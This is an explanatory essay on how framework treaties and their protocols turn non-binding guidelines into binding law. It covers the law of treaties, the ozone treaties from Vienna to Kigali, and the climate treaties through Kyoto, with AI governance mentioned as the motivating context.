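# Framework treaties that move from non-binding guidelines to binding protocols, and their use for AI

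## What a framework treaty is and how its rules become binding

A framework treaty, also called a framework convention, is a binding agreement in which states set shared aims, accept some general duties and create a standing forum. It leaves precise obligations to later agreements, usually called protocols. Governments have used framework treaties mainly for environmental problems. In 1985 they concluded a convention on the ozone layer, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which limits particular chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol similarly followed the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Non-binding guidelines often precede a framework treaty, and some later become law.

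There are many guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) but very little treaty law. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, issued a recommendation on AI in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issued one in 2021. The first AI treaty, a framework convention of the Council of Europe, opened for signature only in September 2024. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas make a qualified case for a global framework convention. Any such plan depends on assumptions about which legal step makes advisory rules binding, whose consent it requires and how long it takes.

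### From signature to binding force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the basic rules on how a treaty comes to bind a state. LegaCarta's entry on the convention, in a guide to trade-related treaties, says it codified customary law that already bound states. Much of it therefore matters even for countries that never joined.

Negotiators first adopt a text. At a conference, this requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless they agree on a different rule. The political scientist Thomas Gehring explains in *Treaty-making and treaty evolution* (2007) that environmental negotiators mostly work by consensus instead, which means a text passes if no state objects. Governments with no strong view count as agreeing, and a single government that objects can hold up the rest.

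States then sign the treaty. They can agree that signing alone will bind them, but large multilateral treaties usually also require ratification, by which a state declares internationally that it consents to be bound. The time between the two lets a government obtain whatever approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament. In the meantime, article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids a signatory to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. For example, a government that has signed a treaty to halve its stocks of a chemical does not have to destroy any yet, but doubling the stocks first, so that halving them changes nothing, would be much harder to defend.

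Most treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have ratified them. If a treaty doesn't specify how it enters into force, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound. Until then, a state that has ratified the treaty is a "contracting state" and not yet a "party". Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so. A party may have entered a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies the effect of some provisions for that state, unless the treaty forbids this. A treaty creates no obligations for states outside it without their consent.

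### What makes a treaty a framework

No rule of international law defines the framework treaty. In *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (2009), the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück found no fixed model, but she found that such treaties all state the objectives of the regime (the treaty and everything states later build on it), place broad commitments on the parties, and set up a general system of governance. Detailed rules and specific targets go into parallel or later agreements.

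Real clauses show how general this first layer can be:

- **Aims.** Article 2 of the climate convention makes it the ultimate objective to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It gives no figure and no year.
- **General duties.** Article 2 of the ozone convention obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" to protect health and the environment against harm from human activities that modify the ozone layer. Each government judges for itself what is appropriate.
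- **Institutions.** Article 7 of the climate convention creates a conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, which reviews how they carry out the convention and takes the decisions needed to apply it.

Each of these clauses also appears in other kinds of treaties. Villalobos and Maas define framework treaties by their two-step process, in which states first accept underspecified obligations and then specify them through protocols. A protocol is legally a separate treaty and binds only the states that ratify it. Usually, only parties to the parent convention may join.

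The alternative is what Matz-Lück calls a "piecemeal" treaty, which regulates one part of a larger problem as it stands during the negotiations and sets up no process for further agreements. The 1963 nuclear test ban comes close. It prohibited tests outright in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but did not ban underground tests. Older environmental treaties also tended to be piecemeal. Koivurova and Pölönen, in a study of environmental assessment in the Baltic, contrast modern regimes, which have built-in means of adapting, with older ones that had no institution to develop them.

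Some treaties fall between these types. In a hybrid treaty, states regulate in detail what they already agree on and leave the rest to protocols. Villalobos and Maas favour this design for AI. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean took a related approach, requiring states to accept substantive protocol obligations when they joined.

Drafters have also long used annexes, which are often technical parts of a treaty that the parties can often change by a simpler procedure than the main text. The 1946 whaling convention was one of the first treaties to work this way. It has a short general text and a "schedule" of detailed catch rules. By the time Gehring wrote, protocols had replaced annexes as the main way of developing environmental treaties.

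States often settle for a bare framework because they cannot agree on more. In 1985 they could not agree to cut ozone-depleting emissions, and in 1992 disagreement kept a commitment to stabilise carbon dioxide emissions out of the climate convention. Gehring defends the approach, arguing that even a bare framework changes the next negotiation. It settles who takes part and how the problem is defined, and reluctant governments repeatedly face reports, new science and demands from other states. He also cites critics. Lawrence Susskind, an expert on environmental negotiation, called the approach "fundamentally flawed", and Downs, Danish and Barsoom, in an article subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?", attacked the idea that empty conventions grow into strong ones. Matz-Lück makes the more modest point that conventions and protocols remain subject to the ordinary law of treaties, so they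 are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements.

### Where guidelines fit

International lawyers commonly use the term "soft law" for written commitments that are not legally binding, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and declarations. "Hard law" is legally binding and consists mainly of treaties in force and national laws. "Hardening" is the process by which soft law becomes hard law.

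Guidelines can come before a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, and states later turned much of its content into binding obligations in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, adopted in 1966.

Governments can also turn a non-binding recommendation into a binding rule under an existing treaty. The London Convention of 1972 regulates the dumping of waste at sea. In 1983 its parties recommended a stop to dumping radioactive waste, and ten years later they adopted a binding ban. The same forum adopted both, so governments did not have to build a new institution or negotiate a new membership.

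Guidelines can also take the place of a treaty. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments could not agree on a convention on forests, so they adopted principles labelled non-legally binding in their title. Writing about environmental regimes in 2007, Gehring considered this use rare and said that soft law mostly serves as a step towards a binding agreement or as a supplement to one. His finding may not apply in fields where governments are warier of treaties.

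It can be uncertain for years whether a non-binding text will precede a treaty or replace one. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, for example, are non-binding, while a UN working group has been drafting a treaty on the same subject. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) argued that a framework convention could make binding the duties on which states already agreed and leave flexibility in how they meet them. According to another article on Völkerrechtsblog, the US administration of the time opposed the draft treaty but was open to exploring a binding framework agreement that would build on the principles.

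### Six routes from advice to obligation

An advisory rule can become binding in at least six ways. They differ most in whose consent they need and in what happens to a government that does nothing.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | A state that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New protocol | Each state that is to be bound, by ratification | Stays outside |
| Amendment of the treaty | Usually a large majority to adopt it, then each state by ratification | Keeps its old obligations |
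| Simplified change to an annex | A set majority, with a period in which parties may object | Usually becomes bound |
| Binding decision of the parties | The parties' meeting, by consensus or a set majority, under a power in the treaty | Becomes bound |
| National law | The lawmaking bodies of one country | Leaves its own law as it was |
| Custom | No formal act, but general practice that states accept as law | Can become bound |

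**A new protocol** suits a subject that the parent treaty covers only in general terms. The 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution in Europe and North America had eight protocols by 2007, which extended its coverage from sulphur dioxide alone to virtually all the important air pollutants. The drawback is that a protocol can be slow to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol took about seven years to enter into force.

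**An amendment** changes the text of an existing treaty. Under article 40 of the United Nations convention, it does not bind a party that declines it, unless the treaty provides otherwise, so parties can end up bound by different versions. In November 2004 the Montreal Protocol had 188 parties, but by Gehring's count its amendments of 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999 were in force for only 175, 164, 121 and 84 of them. It became hard to tell which obligations the parties owed each other. States that join later normally join the amended version. Negotiators can bring an amendment into force sooner by requiring fewer ratifications. The 1990 amendment needed only 20, where the ordinary rule would have required 38.

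Under **a simplified annex change**, a state must act to avoid being bound, rather than to become bound. The conference of the parties adopts the change, and after a fixed period, often 90 days, it takes effect for every party that has not objected. An objection normally protects only the state that makes it, but under some treaties objections can stop the change for everyone. One objection is enough under the 1992 convention on the Baltic Sea, while a 1992 convention on industrial accidents requires 16.

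The "technical" matters decided this way can be controversial. The London Convention's parties used this procedure for the binding ban on dumping radioactive waste, and the parties to CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, use it to decide whether elephants and whales belong on the protected lists. Gehring suspected that governments noticed this, and later treaties mostly limit the procedure to uncontroversial details.

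**A binding decision of the parties** needs no further ratification, because each state consented in advance when it joined a treaty that allows such decisions. The most far-reaching example is the adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, which tightens existing controls and binds all parties. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries. A state that votes against a tighter limit can therefore still be bound by it. Gehring thought states accepted this unusual loss of their veto because the chemicals were well known and negotiators already expected to phase them out. When he wrote, the parties had adopted every adjustment by consensus, and he could find no other treaty system that had copied the procedure.

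If a treaty doesn't clearly give its parties the power to make binding decisions, the legal force of their decisions is open to dispute. In 1994 the parties to the Basel Convention decided to ban exports of hazardous waste from OECD to non-OECD countries. Some parties doubted that a decision could bind them, so in 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment, which did not enter into force until 2019.

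**National law** can make a guideline binding without an international agreement. A parliament can copy the guideline into a statute, which then binds companies and individuals directly, as treaties between states seldom do. Some countries, for example, wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into their constitutions. National law can also fill in a framework treaty, since the parties may leave the details to domestic legislation instead of a protocol. But each country makes the rule binding only for itself and in its own version, and a later parliament can repeal it.

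**Custom** forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows for a treaty rule to bind non-members by becoming custom. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has also contributed to custom, although it began as a non-binding text. States do not ratify customary rules, but a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. Gehring notes that norms that emerge tacitly can only reflect existing behaviour and then stabilise it, which limits their use for any new problem. Governments that want to change behaviour therefore have to write the rule first.

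### Binding and demanding are different properties

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes rules on three separate scales. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary without the others, so a rule can be legally binding but vague.

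The 1985 ozone convention scores high on obligation but low on precision and delegation. It is formally a treaty, but most of its substantive commitments are general or merely exhortatory, and no independent body oversees them. Agenda 21, the action plan from the Rio summit, sets out far more detailed norms on many subjects, but its drafters clearly meant it not to be legally binding. Relatively weak UN agencies carry it out.

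Abbott and colleagues apply the word "soft" to any arrangement that falls well short on some of the scales, so both texts are soft by their definition. In lawyers' narrower usage, only Agenda 21 is soft law, and the ozone convention is hard law with little content.

They also treat a rule's strictness, and whether states obey it, as separate from all three scales. A non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty, and a treaty can very precisely define a duty that doesn't require its parties to change what they do.

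Hardening, in the strict sense, means making rules more legally binding. Adding a protocol to a framework convention mainly makes the rules more precise, because the convention is already binding. The Montreal Protocol, for example, set exact controls on ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987 but still delegated hardly any authority. Rules can even become less precise as they become binding. If states already have detailed guidelines and then conclude a framework treaty with few specifics on the same subject, the treaty may require less than the guidelines recommended.

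## The ozone treaties

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying this ozone. Manufacturers used these cheap, non-toxic gases in refrigerators, spray cans, plastic foam and the cleaning of electronics. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere unchanged. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a little chlorine can destroy a great deal of ozone. According to *Vienna Convention at 40*, a short history by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), industry challenged the hypothesis for years, and estimates of the likely damage swung widely as new research came in.

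### Advice first

In May 1977 UNEP's Governing Council, the group of governments that directed it, backed a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer and set up a committee to coordinate the science. (UNEP's history dates the plan to 1976.) The plan covered monitoring, the effects of ozone loss, and ways to weigh the costs and benefits of controls, but it did not limit CFCs.

The council first gave advice about the chemicals themselves in April 1980. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) records that the council recommended "significant reductions" in the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, and no increase in the capacity to make them. The council did not specify a percentage or a date.

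The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and the European Community capped its CFC production capacity and cut the use of CFCs in sprays. The *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* later described those controls as "of limited effect".

Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, gave negotiators the global figures in January 1985. Production of the two main CFCs in 1983 was 21% below its 1974 peak. Since 1976 their use in sprays had fallen by 51%, but all other uses had grown by 56%, and an industry report showed output rising again by about 7% in one year. Advice and national laws had reduced spray use, which was the easiest to replace, but growth in other uses was starting to offset that reduction.

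### Why the first protocol failed

In May 1981 the Governing Council began work on a framework convention. Experts from 50 states attended at least one of the four sessions held between January 1982 and January 1985. Finland, Norway and Sweden supplied the first draft and later proposed an annex with controls on CFCs. By early 1984 the controls had moved into a separate draft protocol, so the convention could go ahead without them.

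In January 1985, the negotiators split between two plans. Six countries known as the Toronto group (Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States) offered four options, most of them aimed at spray cans. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity and some reduction in sprays. Each side was largely proposing what it already did at home, so the other would bear most of the cost.

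Each side also had good arguments against the other's plan. The American expert said the European ceiling was so far above current production that irreparable damage might occur before it had any effect. The European expert replied that the Toronto plan was only a short-term ban on sprays and ignored long-term growth in other uses. Tolba's figures supported him on this. The European chemical industry presented model results in which the threat was distant and a capacity ceiling could contain it.

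Another expert wanted to wait for more science before regulating at all. The working group sent both texts to the diplomatic conference as alternatives, and the conference could not choose between them either.

### What governments agreed in Vienna

A conference of thirty-six states adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer on 22 March 1985. UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985) contains the treaty and the resolutions that governments passed with it. Besides the general duty to take "appropriate measures", the parties agreed to research and observe the ozone layer (article 3), exchange scientific, technical and legal information (article 4), and report what they had done (article 5). CFCs appear only in an annex, listed with carbon dioxide and water vapour among the substances thought capable of modifying ozone.

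The convention settled how later rules would work. The conference of the parties can adopt protocols. Amending a protocol requires consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority, followed by ratification. States may not make reservations.

In a resolution on CFCs, the conference also asked UNEP to convene a new working group, called for a workshop on the costs and effects of different controls, and authorised a diplomatic conference on a protocol "if possible in 1987". It urged states to control their emissions "to the maximum extent practicable" in the meantime. Japan did not block the resolution, but declared that the decision on whether to continue work on a protocol should wait for further scientific results, and that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions.

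Twenty states signed the convention in Vienna, but most were slow to ratify it. It entered into force on 22 September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the Montreal Protocol. Negotiators therefore agreed the protocol's first cuts under a non-binding resolution with a target date, without any help from the convention's legal force. The shared forum, the agreed agenda and the joint study of the evidence may well have helped them a lot.

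### From Vienna to Montreal

In May 1985, two months after the conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted such a loss. Satellite data soon confirmed that the "ozone hole" extended over most of Antarctica.

The Antarctic ozone hole had a limited effect on the Montreal Protocol because scientists could not yet show that CFCs had caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates left the hole out of their negotiations for this reason. It did raise public concern and make delay look riskier. The decisive measurements of chlorine chemistry over Antarctica came only as governments were concluding the protocol in 1987, and they did more to drive the later tightening of its controls.

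Industry's position changed in September 1986, when the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American producers and users, came out in favour of international limits on growth. DuPont, the largest producer, took a similar position. American companies expected their own government to regulate them anyway, because a lawsuit by environmentalists was putting pressure on it. An international agreement would at least put their European and Japanese competitors under the same limits. DuPont also resumed its research on substitutes, which it had largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely.

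Formal talks began in Geneva on 1 December 1986 (UNEP, *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1986). The United States proposed a freeze followed by a phase-out of up to 95%. The European Community at first offered little more than a freeze. Britain and France were reluctant to go further, while West Germany was increasingly willing. The two sides eventually agreed on a 50% cut.

Governments adopted the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* on 16 September 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Industrialised parties had to freeze their CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. Halons were subject only to a freeze, from 1992.

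The drafters made the 50% cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents would have needed to meet both thresholds to stop it, whereas in 1985 a few of them had been able to block cuts by withholding agreement.

### Terms that brought other countries in

A country that gives up CFCs bears the cost, but every country benefits from the ozone it saves. Governments could therefore be tempted to stay out of the Montreal Protocol, and factories could move to countries that stayed out. The protocol deals with this through its rules on entry into force, trade, developing countries and funding.

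Under the Vienna Convention, a protocol needs 11 ratifications to enter into force unless it provides otherwise. Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol also required the ratifying states to represent at least two-thirds of estimated global consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. So 11 small consumers could not bring the treaty into force on their own, and no large producer had to accept cuts before most of its competitors had done so. But countries accounting for more than a third of consumption could have delayed the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date allowed.

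Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in January 1990, and later to ban exports to them. Parties also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing these from non-parties. A country outside the treaty risked losing its suppliers and customers, and this risk grew with every country that joined. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this threat did more than anything else to make participation stable. A non-party could escape the ban if a meeting of the parties found that it fully complied with the controls, so the penalty applied to countries that failed to control the chemicals, not to every country that declined to sign.

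Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person a year an extra ten years to comply. Many governments found this insufficient. By mid-1990 the 60 parties accounted for over 90% of production and consumption of these chemicals, but China and India had stayed out. Both planned for many more households to have refrigerators. One developing country complained at the parties' London meeting that its CFC quota was forcing it to turn investors away.

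Article 10 of UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) establishes the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised parties pay for the fund, which covers developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of complying with the Montreal Protocol. For example, if a refrigerator factory has to buy new equipment to replace CFCs, the fund can pay the additional cost but not for the whole factory. An executive committee with equal numbers of members from developing and industrialised countries supervises the spending. The fund began work on 1 January 1991 with an initial three-year budget of $160 million, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined.

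The amended article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on whether they receive the money and technology. If a country cannot meet its obligations because this support hasn't arrived, it may notify the secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they consider the matter.

UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) shows the immediate effect. India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, but that the new one met many of their concerns and she would recommend it to her government. China's representative also promised to recommend ratification. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

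### One adjustment, step by step

By 1990 scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone losses and had measured declines over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. Halving CFC production would clearly not be enough, so the parties used the adjustment procedure in article 2, paragraph 9.

The adjustment procedure starts with an expert assessment under article 6. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the parties must then try to reach consensus. They reached it in London on 29 June 1990. The earlier plan was to halve the use of the original five CFCs. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) sets out the new schedule, which cuts their use to 50% of 1986 levels from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000.

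If consensus had failed, the parties could have voted on the adjustment. The rule then in force required support from two-thirds of those voting, and the countries in favour had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. If 21 developing countries with special terms under article 5 and 32 industrialised countries had voted, which is roughly how the London meeting was made up, the adjustment would have needed 36 of the 53 votes. The industrialised countries could have carried it with only four developing countries on their side. A few large consumers could have blocked it if together they used more than half of the chemicals.

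The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for separate majorities of developing countries and of all other countries. The same proposal would still need 36 votes, but they would have to include at least 11 of the 21 developing countries and 17 of the 32 others. The change ended large consumers' special power to block proposals and let developing countries block them as a group.

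No adjustment seems ever to have gone to a vote. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest in 2018. Those made since Gehring's study also appear to have passed by consensus.

The effect of the unused voting rule is hard to judge. It may have discouraged governments from holding out alone, but it did not give the most ambitious ones what they wanted. Before the London meeting, the European Community wanted to halve CFC use by 1991–92 and end it by 1997, or at least before 2000, according to a written answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British parliament. The Community then accepted the slower schedule, and the European Commission's representative said it did so reluctantly.

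A group of governments responded with a non-binding declaration that they would phase out CFCs by 1997 at the latest. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties adjusted the binding deadline for industrialised countries to 1996. According to a United Nations handbook, those adjustments took effect for all parties on 22 September 1993. A voluntary promise became a stricter, binding rule in a little over three years because a procedure for doing so already existed.

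*Treaty Amendment Procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, reports that some analysts fear such procedures could bind states with few diplomats without their consent, while others welcome them as a way around the consensus rule. A party to the Montreal Protocol that strongly objects to an adjustment can withdraw after an initial period by giving one year's notice, but this protection is weakened by the trade bans it would then face as a non-party.

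### Why new chemicals take longer

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and each state must ratify the amendment. The London meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment on the same day. The adjustments tightened limits on the original chemicals, and the London Amendment added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform.

The UN Secretary-General circulated the adjustments on 7 September 1990, and they bound every party six months later. The amendment needed 20 ratifications, and at about that time only Canada and New Zealand had accepted it, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director* (1991). It entered into force on 10 August 1992, according to the American Society of International Law's 1993 reprint of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

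| | London adjustments | London Amendment | Kigali Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Five CFCs and three halons already under control | Ten other CFCs and two solvents | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |
| Adopted | 29 June 1990 | 29 June 1990 | 15 October 2016 |
| Needed to take effect | Six months after circulation | 20 ratifications | 20 ratifications |
| In force | 7 March 1991 | 10 August 1992 | 1 January 2019 |
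| Binds | All parties | Parties that ratify | Parties that ratify |

Amendment is the slower route, and the most recent one took about seven years from first proposal to agreement. It covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners and do almost no harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Small island states and the North American governments began proposing controls in 2009, but India and others argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaties. Countries reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after negotiators had divided them into groups with different schedules. Most industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut by 80%, and a smaller group that includes India has until 2047 to cut by 85%.

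The Kigali Amendment quickly gained twenty ratifications, but not from some of the largest users of HFCs. China and India joined in 2021. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law to reduce HFCs, and in 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. By 2025 more than 160 parties had ratified it. Parties can use the adjustment procedure to tighten the HFC schedule, so a country that ratifies Kigali also accepts limits set later.

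The trade rules also give states a reason to ratify amendments. Since the London Amendment, article 4 has treated a party that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical. For HFCs this threat is distant, because the trade restrictions are not due to start until 2033.

### The ozone layer today

The parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. Ozone recovers slowly because the old chemicals remain in the atmosphere for decades. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018) put recovery around the middle of the century. The 2022 scientific assessment by UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over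 the Antarctic.

The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any single year is weak evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering, because it depends heavily on the weather. Several holes between 2020 and 2023 were large and long-lasting, but US government scientists ranked the 2025 hole as the fifth smallest since 1992. A 2025 study in *Nature*, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provides better evidence. The researchers compared the pattern of ozone change by season and altitude with model simulations and concluded, with about 95% confidence, that the decline in ozone-depleting substances explained the recovery they saw.

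Compliance has not been perfect. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Researchers had discovered the problem through independent atmospheric monitoring, not through the treaty's reporting system or compliance committee. Governments had promised to support this kind of work in the 1985 convention, which otherwise imposed few obligations.

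### Good design or an easy problem?

Sceptics attribute this success to favourable economics. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several of them stood to profit from selling the replacements. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out that, by the American government's estimates, the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if it had acted alone. On this view, the main producers were about to do what the Montreal Protocol required anyway, and its procedures contributed little to the success.

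Cheap substitutes can't fully explain the protocol, because they were partly a result of it. Before 1987, governments and companies sharply cut CFCs in spray cans without a treaty. Spray cans were the use with the cheapest substitutes, and other uses continued to grow. At the talks in January 1985, Canada's expert described the existing alternatives in refrigeration and foam as costly. Substitutes for those uses became affordable only after companies invested in them, which they did because they expected regulation.

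The economic argument is also weaker for developing countries. In 1990 China and India had little reason to stop producing a useful chemical that richer countries had used freely for decades. They agreed to join when the London meeting created the fund and the trade bans were about to tighten.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties added to the protocol in 1992, gives the sceptics a stronger case. The same voting rules, trade limits and fund applied to it. But some farmers had no substitute they considered adequate, and when the industrialised countries' phase-out date arrived in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its former use. The parties went on granting smaller exemptions for years. The protocol's procedures helped governments move quickly once they could see an affordable way to comply, and the fund and trade rules brought in countries that would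 otherwise have stayed out. But the parties used the same procedures to grant exemptions when a powerful industry saw no affordable way to comply.

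## The climate treaties

Governments had the ozone treaties as precedents when they negotiated the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC). Its preamble cites both the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and describes early action by developed countries as "a first step". The convention opened for signature in Rio in June 1992 and entered into force in March 1994. But unlike ozone-depleting chemicals, which a small group of manufacturers produced, carbon dioxide came mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which supplied most of the world's energy. Cheap substitutes for these fuels were still many years away.

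### An aim instead of a target

The convention places its heavier duties on the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I, which include Russia and other former communist states in Europe. All parties must compile inventories of their emissions and run programmes to limit them. Annex I parties must also adopt policies to limit their emissions and report on the results.

The European Community and Japan wanted these countries to return their carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States did not want a binding target, so the drafters put the date and the level in different paragraphs. Article 4(2)(a) recognises that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help, but doesn't specify which levels. Article 4(2)(b) specifies 1990 levels but sets no deadline, and requires countries to report details of their policies and projected emissions "with the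 aim of returning" to those levels. In an earlier draft, published by the United Nations, negotiators had called the same figure a "guideline". Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* confirms that the United States insisted on keeping the aim non-binding.

Between 1990 and 2000, emissions from the richer Annex I countries rose by about 8%, with increases in the United States, Canada and Japan. Emissions from the former communist countries in Annex I fell by more than a third as their industries collapsed, so total Annex I emissions ended the decade slightly below their 1990 level.

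### From the Berlin Mandate to Kyoto

Article 4 also required the parties to review at their first conference whether these commitments were adequate. The parties met in Berlin in March 1995 and concluded that the commitments were inadequate. Sweden's chief negotiator, who chaired the working group on the subject, recalls in *Process and Substance* that the group met practically every day. The conference adopted its decision, the Berlin Mandate, in the early hours of 7 April.

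The mandate opened negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument, which the parties were to finish in 1997. Negotiators were to set quantified limits for industrialised countries within fixed periods after 2000. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* reports that governments also agreed to introduce no new commitments for developing countries. The mandate did not itself oblige anyone to cut emissions. Like the 1985 Vienna resolution, it gave negotiators a task and a deadline, which they met.

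The parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997. Under article 3, Annex I parties "shall" keep their emissions within assigned amounts, with a view to cutting the group's total to at least 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. The encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* lists targets ranging from an 8% cut for the European Union to a 10% increase for Iceland. The United States was to cut emissions by 7% and Japan and Canada by 6%, while Russia had only to stay at its 1990 level.

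Each target applied to total emissions over the five years. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had to cut by 8% could emit 92 million tonnes a year on average, or 460 million in total. If it emitted 480 million, it had to buy allowances for the other 20 million from a country with some to spare, or earn credits by paying for cuts elsewhere.

Developing countries had accepted the Berlin Mandate because it exempted them from new commitments, but the exemption also helped keep the United States out of the Kyoto Protocol. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a climate agreement that bound only industrialised countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush withdrew American support in 2001.

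### Why Russia's ratification decided the matter

Under article 25, the Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries that together accounted for at least 55% of Annex I carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The United States accounted for 36% of those emissions and Russia for 17%, according to the Sun Journal. Without the United States, the other Annex I countries could reach 64%, which was enough. Without Russia as well, they could reach only 47%. If the United States had ratified, the total could have reached 83% without Russia. So Russia could block the protocol only because the United States had left, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* also explains.

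Smaller countries gained bargaining power too. Australia, with about 2%, also refused to ratify, which lowered the highest possible total to 62%. Japan, with about 8.5%, could then have stopped the protocol by refusing as well. In 2001 negotiators granted Japan, Canada and Russia generous allowances for carbon absorbed by their forests, and Japan ratified the next year.

Russia did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol until November 2004. The protocol demanded little of Russia, whose emissions were already far below its target and which could hope to sell its surplus emission allowances, but Russia could gain something by waiting. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said this would help speed up ratification. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 with 128 parties, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol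 to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004). The Montreal Protocol had a similar threshold based on consumption, but the largest consumer of the chemicals wanted that treaty.

### Canada's exit and the Doha Amendment

By 2009 Canada's emissions were about 17% above their 1990 level, against a Kyoto Protocol target of 6% below. In December 2011 its environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw from the protocol, and said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Withdrawal required a year's notice, so it took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

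The protocol's main penalty would have had little force even if Canada had stayed. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30%. The penalty only affected countries that accepted a target for the next period, and any country could decline one.

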